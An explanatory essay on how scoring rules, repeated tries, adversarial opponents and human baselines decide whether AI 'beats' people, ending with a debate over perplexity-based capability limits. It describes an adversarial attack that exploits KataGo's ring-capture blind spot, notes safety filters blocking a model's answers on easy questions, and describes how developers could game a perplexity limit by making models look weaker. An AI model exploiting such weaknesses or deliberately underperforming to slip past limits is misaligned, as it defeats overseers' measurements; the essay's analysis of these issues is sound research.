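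A test that counts ties as successes can still produce a low figure. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and counts a project as automated if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out. Both tests count ties, so most of the gap between 15.8% and 83% must come from differences in the projects and in what the judges would accept.

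## Consistency: one try, repeated tries and the weakest point

Testers can score the same ability in at least three ways. They can count how often a contestant succeeds on one try, require success on every repeat and close variant of a question, or set the contestant against an opponent looking for a weakness. A machine may beat people under one rule but not under another. Google researchers compared one-try and repeated-try scores on easy questions. In the board game Go, other researchers found an opponent that regularly beats a program stronger than any professional.

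### Ten right answers in a row

A contestant who is right 97% of the time has about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of being right ten times in a row. This assumes the tries are independent, meaning that a miss on one does not change the chance of a miss on the next.

Real errors tend to cluster on particular questions, as they do in office tasks. A model that can't separate overlapping objects in a picture will miscount them nearly every time, though it may never get a simple sum wrong. It therefore succeeds on every repeat more often than multiplying its one-try success rate suggests. Clustering can also change who wins. Suppose an erratic contestant has a 97% chance on every question, while a steady one always gets 90% of the questions right and always misses the other 10%. On one try, the erratic contestant leads by 97 to 90. If a question counts only when every try succeeds, the steady one leads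 from four tries onward, and by 90 to 74 at ten tries.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the multiplication rule for independent tries and adds that real runs often deviate from it. The deviation can be large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran AI agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 succeeded on 46% of tries overall, but it succeeded on all 20 tries at 44 tasks and failed all 20 at another 77. If every try at every task had been an independent 46% chance, there would almost certainly have been no tasks of either kind.

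The ranking of models in that test depends on how many tries must succeed. Kimi K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, the most of any model, but its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row was only 18%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest chance of doing that, at 48%. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked fifth on a single try, was second at 47%. The coding olympiads use a similar rule to the one that favours Kimi K3, since one success in 50 submissions is enough.

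### Sixteen tries at an easy question

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied the strict rule to 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. In one group, each picture contains coloured lettering, and the contestant must list the colours of every word's second letter, every word's third letter, all the vowels, or every word's second consonant.

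Each of 18 models tried every question six times. The researchers used these results to estimate the chance that a model would answer each of the four variants in a group correctly four times, for 16 right answers in a row. One wrong answer in the 24 tries at a group cuts the group's score from 100% to 33%, because four tries drawn at random from the six at that question avoid the wrong answer only a third of the time.

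| Rule | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 tries right | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | not measured |
| One try | 97.8% | 95.6% | 68.7% | 90.8% |
| All 16 tries right | 92.4% | 80.5% | 18.6% | not measured |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% when all 16 tries at a question had to be right. If errors had been independent from one try to the next, the average would have been about 60%. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors came from about a dozen questions that it missed almost every time.

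The strict rule hardly changes the order of the models, but it widens the gaps between them. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and by 29.4 points over 16 tries. Part of that gap comes from safety filters, which blocked Claude's answer on 1.6% of tries. Without these refusals, its score would have been 67.4% instead of 63.0%.

### The missing human score

Four people each tried one question from every group, once, with pen and paper and no calculator. They usually took about a minute per question, and 90.8% of their answers were right. Nobody tried the other three variants or repeated a question, so no human score exists under the repeated-try rule, as Kelly and colleagues acknowledge.

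Nobody can get all 16 tries right more often than they get a particular one right, so the one-try figure limits the average person's score to about 91%, unless practice helped. If errors were independent, the average person would score only about 21%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4% is just above the top of that range, but the gap is well within the margin of error. The next four models scored between 80% and 87%, so we can't tell from the data whether they are more consistent than the average person.

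Repeating a question also tests a person differently, because a person will remember the first answer and probably give it again, while a model starts each try with no memory of earlier ones. One try at each of the four variants would be a cleaner comparison. At a minute per question, a person could finish the whole test in roughly nine hours.

On one try, the five best models beat the average tester but not the four testers pooled. The pooled testers would score 100% if their group answer counted as right whenever three of them were right, because the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three solved.

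### Questions chosen because a model failed

Kelly and colleagues kept a candidate question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They applied a similar filter to the variants, with seven models. These filters discarded questions that every model reliably got right, while the human filter did the opposite and discarded questions that people found hard. Before the human filter, people had answered only 80.3% of the 315 candidates correctly.

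Both filters favour people, which makes the best models' lead on one try more impressive. But the filters also make the test a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. A model that missed one easy question in a thousand would score near zero on a test made up only of the questions it misses.

The mix of subjects also affects how models compare with people. On the candidate questions, people did best on pictures (84%) and worst on mathematical and step-by-step tasks (76%). On the final questions, models did worst on pictures (83%) and best on the mathematical tasks (98%). Because the two sets of questions differ, only the order of the subjects is comparable. Visual errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, and a version with fewer pictures would have favoured the models.

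Selection may also have affected the ranking of companies, in which OpenAI's models took the top two places. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the filters did not target them directly. But three of the seven models used as filters came from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the test is somewhat harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. Google's researchers built the test, so this bias, if it exists, worked against their own company.

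### An amateur beats the Go program

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Go programs have been far stronger than professionals for years. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use the copy's neural network to predict its replies.

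Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is estimated to be much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

The attacker is a weak player. A novice on the research team beat it by 65.5 and 36.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The attacker beats KataGo by drawing it into building a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and a novice beats the attacker, so no system that gives each player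 a single rating, such as Elo, can predict all three results.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then used the trick without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then playing on the Go server KGS. In the remaining game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a top human could beat practically anyone. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), the research group's own account, describes the strategy as simple enough to teach to a person and reports that other leading Go programs have a similar weakness.

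### Three attempts at a repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker could no longer win, but after more training it won 47% of games against the repaired version.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. They put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. They also built a new Go program on a different type of neural network, in case the old type caused the weakness. The table shows the win rate of an attacker trained against each version.

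| Version | 4,096 positions a move | 65,536 positions a move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |
| Different type of network | – | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that KataGo's repairs made it worse. Each repair worked against the attackers KataGo had trained on but failed against a new one, which usually used a variation on the ring. An exception was a "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 positions a move, but did worse against deeper searches.

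David Wu, who created KataGo, explained the difficulty in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about these experiments. Rings vary in size, in the groups inside and around them, and in many other ways, so there are too many combinations to cover one by one. KataGo learns by playing itself, and rings rarely arise in those games, so it gets too little practice with them. A commenter on another post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than one game in 1,000. Even if KataGo lost every such game, its win rate in ordinary play would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, so its rating would hardly change.

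The newest version tested dates from May 2024, and no attack on a later version seems to have appeared. The attacks may also have become harder for people to use. Experts could reproduce several of them by hand, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, on the project's website, describes one attack on the December 2023 version as hard for people to learn.

Researchers have changed their wording in response. Adam Gleave, who led the work, told Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his group now says "typically superhuman", and Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, *human-robust*, which roughly means that there is no point in a game where a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably do much better. None of the repaired programs met this standard, because even an amateur would know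 to capture the small group inside the ring first.

### Which rule for which use

The one-try average is the right measure when each error does separate harm. A system that processes 1,000 forms with 97% accuracy makes about 30 errors, whether they cluster or not. Clustered errors may be easier to handle, because an employer who knows which forms cause trouble can give those to a person.

Repeated-try scoring suits work where one failure ruins the result, such as a process with 16 steps that must all succeed, or where people need the same treatment each time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that users lose trust in an agent that approves a request on one run and denies it on the next. But consistency alone is not enough, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more runs where results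 vary or mistakes are more serious, and recommends that testers set the minimum acceptable results before they start. Otherwise they could choose the number of repeats that favors the system they prefer.

Testing against an attacker makes sense when somebody stands to gain from a failure, as in fraud or computer security. A low score is strong evidence of a weakness, but a high one may only mean that nobody has searched hard enough. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before they did.

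People rarely face either of the stricter rules. No researcher has trained a program on thousands of games against a frozen copy of a professional, so nobody knows what weaknesses it would find. The novice's win over the attacker doesn't settle the question, because the attacker had trained to beat KataGo and played as if the novice were KataGo. A rule that allowed every kind of opponent would also be useless for comparing KataGo with a professional, because KataGo itself would beat the professional nearly every time. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for attackers that beat KataGo but lose to ordinary players, since losing to such an attacker points to a specific weakness rather than a stronger opponent.

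The comparison is still uneven, but part of that reflects a real difference between humans and AI systems. A professional who lost a ring of stones this way would be on guard in the next game. A frozen copy of KataGo will lose to the same trick as often as an opponent plays it, and so will any other system that its makers do not update.

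## Ways to test whether a claim survives a change of rule

Testers can check whether a claim that a machine beats people depends on the scoring rule, and readers often can too if the testers publish enough detail. The simplest way to let readers check is to report right answers, wrong answers, blanks, time and number of tries separately. Readers can rescore the 2025 collegiate programming finals from such details, but not India's JEE Advanced, for which they have only total marks.

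*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), proposes measuring general intelligence with a profile instead of a single score. It divides thinking into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes reporting, for each one, the percentage of people in a human sample that the system outperforms.

A profile that shows a system above the human median on all ten faculties can make it look more ordinary than it is. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all ten. Abilities tend to go together in people, so the true share is larger, but the system is still far from a typical person, who is above the median on about half the faculties.

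Separate component scores can also hide a choice of rule, because each faculty's score combines several tasks. Burnell and colleagues do not say whether to add up the task scores or fit a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each item. They exclude response speed from the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, but they want testers to measure it.

If the machine is behind on no component, changing the weights can't put it behind overall. Noise makes this harder to establish as the list of components grows. Suppose a machine is better on all ten components, and each test has a 90% chance of showing its lead. If the errors are independent, the results will show it ahead on all ten only 35% of the time. But a short list may leave out a component on which the machine is weak.

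### Varying the weights

When neither side dominates, the tester can calculate which weights put the machine ahead. Suppose it leads by *a* points on one component and trails by *b* on another. If the first carries weight *w* and the second 1 − *w*, the machine is ahead when *wa* > (1 − *w*)*b*, or

*w* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

A machine that is 6 points more accurate than people but 2 points less consistent leads whenever accuracy carries more than a quarter of the weight. Alibaba's reading system would lead only if the measure it did better on carried at least about 95% of the weight.

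Suppose the machine leads by *a* on one component of the score and trails by *b* and *c* on two others. It then leads overall in a share *a*²/((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)) of all possible weightings. For a lead of 6 points and deficits of 2 and 3, that is exactly half. But the share depends on the units. If the tester stretches the third scale so that the deficit of 3 becomes 12, the machine leads in only a quarter of the weightings, although nobody's performance has changed. It is better to state the range as an exchange rate, such as "the machine leads unless the penalty for an error is more than two thirds of the credit for a right answer". This holds on any scale, and users can compare it with the penalty they would choose themselves.

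How much a ranking changes depends on which rules the tester tries. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares 72 ways of ranking language models, including Elo-style ratings, voting methods from elections and schemes that give hard questions more weight. Each of 20 models answered every question on four 30-question mathematics tests 80 times. The reference ranking was by average accuracy over all 80 tries.

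Kendall's *τ* measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so a *τ* of 0.95 means that about five pairs have swapped. The last two columns of the table below convert the published values of *τ* in this way, ignoring ties.

| Test | Other rules that gave exactly the reference order (of 71) | Pairs swapped by the average rule | Pairs swapped by the most different rule |
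|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20 | 6 | 30 |
| AIME 2025 | 19 | 6 | 22 |
| HMMT 2025 | 34 | 5 | 23 |
| BrUMO 2025 | 26 | 4 | 20 |

More than half of the rules changed the order of the models on every test, but they usually reversed only a few pairs, probably of models with similar scores. The largest changes came from some of the voting methods and from weighting questions by difficulty.

The 72 rules agree closely partly because many of them are similar. Suppose one model beats another on a question when it is right and the other is wrong. Its wins minus its losses equal its right answers minus the other's, so any rule that awards each pairing to the model with more wins must rank models by accuracy. All 72 rules also use the same record of right and wrong answers. None of them counts blanks, time or cost, and the study compares models only with one another. It therefore offers little evidence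 about how often a claim comparing models with people would hold under an error penalty or a different time limit.

### Reporting uncertainty

In the same study, luck mattered more than the choice of rule. When Hariri and colleagues used only one try per question, even the best method on each test ordered roughly 13 to 21 pairs differently from the reference. With all 80 tries available, a typical change of rule swapped four to six pairs.

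A margin of error shows how much the gap between two scores could vary by chance. Giving both sides the same questions narrows it, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. Suppose a machine scores 82% and a person 80%, each on 500 questions. If they answered different questions, the standard error of the two-point gap would be about 2.5 points. If they answered the same ones, and the machine alone was right on 30 and the person alone on 20, it would be about 1.4 points. The lead would still be inconclusive, but the same number of questions would measure it more precisely.

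Statistical margins of error leave out some of the most important doubts. Burnell and colleagues list three sources of uncertainty: the quality of the tasks, whether the tasks measure the intended ability, and the randomness of the system's answers. Running the test more times reduces only the last of these, so a badly chosen test can still give a wrong result after a thousand runs.

### Which people, and under what limits

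Romero and colleagues summarise a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found three common faults in human baselines for AI tests. Samples were small or consisted of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answered different sets of questions, and testers did not report uncertainty. Kang and colleagues found similar gaps in their audit of picture-question benchmarks. Of the 101 reports, 52 gave no human result, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people it came from.

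These omissions can hide large differences. One benchmark, V\*, asks about small details in large pictures, and its published human score is 99%. People in the controlled study scored at most 61% on a sample of its questions, even though the researchers had cut the choices to two. The participants could not zoom in, which probably explains much of the gap. A model that scored 80% would be far below the published human score but far above the people in the study.

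Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them look for as long as they like. They also recommend giving people and models identical answer options, because restoring the original options lowered human accuracy by 16 to 21 points. Where details matter, testers should allow zooming or label the human score as limited by the display. The researchers describe the result as a standard reference rather than the best that people can do.

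Stating the limits doesn't make them equally demanding, since a machine can use the same hour to make thousands of attempts.

Testers must also decide whom to recruit. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions, answer format and tools as the machine. They reason that a sample should cover the range of human ability, but that most real tasks need knowledge people acquire by adulthood and through schooling. Such a sample would be much better than volunteers from one city or website. It would be the wrong baseline for a claim about experts, though, because the 99th percentile of a sample of 1,000 adults depends on the ten highest scorers, and perhaps none of them is a chess master or a topologist. Burnell and colleagues avoid using the sample's maximum because its uncertainty is hard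 to estimate.

Romero and colleagues would replace the single "human level" with a scale. A question's level is −log(*p*) in base *B*, where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a thousand at level 3. A model might then reach level 4 in knowledge and level 2 in reasoning, and the scale would show how unusual each would be in a person.

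Nobody has tested the whole world, so one group of researchers starts from existing data such as the PISA and TIMSS school tests. They describe the test takers to a language model and ask it to estimate how the world's population would do, allowing for age, schooling, language and forgetting. If 40% of pupils solve a question and the estimate for the world is 10%, the question moves from level 0.4 to level 1. They checked the method by predicting the results of whole samples from those of subgroups, and report low errors for the best version. They have no such check for the last step, from the samples to the world. That step is also weakest at the top of the scale, where the data may contain no correct answers to a question that one person in 100,000 can answer.

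### Fixing the rule in advance

A tester who chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can easily find a favourable one. If a machine and a person are equally good, each rule has an even chance of favouring the machine, and at least one of five unrelated rules will favour it 97% of the time. Real rules applied to the same answers tend to agree, which lowers the figure, but it stays above 50%.

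McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) worked with 23 experts to develop *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Under this standard, a company should report which results would show that a model has or lacks the ability, what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it registered these conditions in advance. It should also report the number of runs, the uncertainty and the results under alternative conditions. If there is a human baseline, the report should explain who took part, how the testers recruited and motivated them, and how their test differed from the model's. If there isn't one, the report should explain why and offer another comparison. Under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), testers should likewise publish an analysis plan before the run and define what counts as correct.

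*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against STREAM and found that the reports included many details inconsistently and omitted a few altogether. McCaslin and colleagues also mention companies that tested several variants of a model on a benchmark, or compared their model's score with a competitor's outdated one.

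STREAM covers only how well a company reports a test, so a company can follow every item and still use a poor test. A rule fixed in advance can also turn out to be bad. Keeping FrontierMath's faulty answers, for instance, would have been worse than changing them. Testers who have a good reason to change a rule can publish the scores under both versions, so that readers can see whether the change decided the winner.

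### A procedure for readers

A reader can apply these methods to a published claim in six steps.

1. Find out who the humans were, and whether their score is an average, the best individual or a pooled result.
2. Check that people and the machine answered the same questions in the same format, and look for the limits on time, tools and tries.
3. List both sides' results on each component. If the machine leads on all of them, go to step 5.
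4. Calculate the exchange rate at which the order flips, and decide which side of it your own use falls on.
5. Compare the lead with the margin of error, including the error in the human score.
6. Find out whether the testers chose the rule before they saw the results. If they didn't, try the most obvious alternative.

Alibaba's 2018 claim fails at step 4. OpenAI would lose its first place at the 2025 collegiate programming finals only under a harsh penalty for rejected tries. Without answers to the first two steps, "superhuman" means only that the machine outscored some people on some version of the test.

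### When a decision needs one number

A decision such as a hospital's purchase needs a single ranking, so someone has to choose how to weight the components. The person making the decision can do this, because they know what harm the errors would do, so the tester can report all ten components and the conditions under which each contestant wins without choosing the weights.

Suppose a machine and a radiologist each check 1,000 X-rays, of which 100 show a fracture. The machine misses 2 fractures and raises 180 false alarms. The radiologist misses 5 and raises 45. The machine misses 3 fewer fractures but raises 135 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if one missed fracture does more harm than 45 false alarms. That may well be true in an emergency department, where a false alarm leads to a second look, but it is unlikely to be true for a researcher sorting old images. If so, scores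 weighted for these two uses would rank the machine and the radiologist differently.

The intended use may also call for a different test. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most AI evaluation should measure how well people and machines work together, because a contest between a machine and a person each working alone doesn't measure that. They cite research in which making a model more accurate could make the team less useful, because people found the more complex model harder to predict. They accept that team tests are slow and expensive, and would keep tests of the machine alone for quick screening and for cases such as self-driving cars. Burnell and colleagues agree that general tests can't replace a trial in the actual job.

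Choosing weights to suit the intended use works less well when many people must accept the same number, because they have different uses and some of them gain from a particular choice of weights.

### A disputed measure for capability limits

OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman raised this problem on 30 November 2026 when they called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to OpenAI, the limits would change over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI refers to *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress.

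In pretraining, a language model learns to give a probability to every possible next word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. This loss is the log score from the forecasting tournaments with its sign reversed. The model's perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

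Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published losses for 13 of the company's models on code they had not trained on. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right next word rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

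In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Pachocki argued developers could use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Mowshowitz also quotes a member of METR who thought perplexity was a much better basis than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently.

Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that he named himself. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, is remote from tests that could guide action, ignores progress made outside pretraining, and has an unknown minimum. The unknown minimum affects how to read any improvement. A fall in loss from 0.5 to 0.4 removes a fifth of the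 avoidable loss if the floor is zero, but half if the floor is 0.3.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit set at GPT-4o's loss would have allowed o3. Such a limit would also give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

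Developers could also game a limit on perplexity, since it would reward them for making their models look weak rather than strong. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose one word in 500 contains a Z and the model gives each of those words a one-in-a-billion chance. That adds about 0.04 to its loss, equal to nearly two years of progress at the pace before 2026, while hardly changing the model's useful abilities. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be better than none, and harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case.

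The published curves compare each company's models with its own earlier ones, not with people, so to put a bound on how far AI exceeds human ability, someone would have to ask people to predict the same text or link loss to a test that people have taken. The example of GPT-4o and o3 suggests that such a link would not hold for long.

Other measures could fill some of the gaps. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Lorica thinks the first two deserve at least as much attention as model performance. Developers could avoid arguing over weights by setting a limit for each measure and agreeing to stop when any one is passed. But each added measure would raise the chance of a false alarm. With five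 independent measures that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%.
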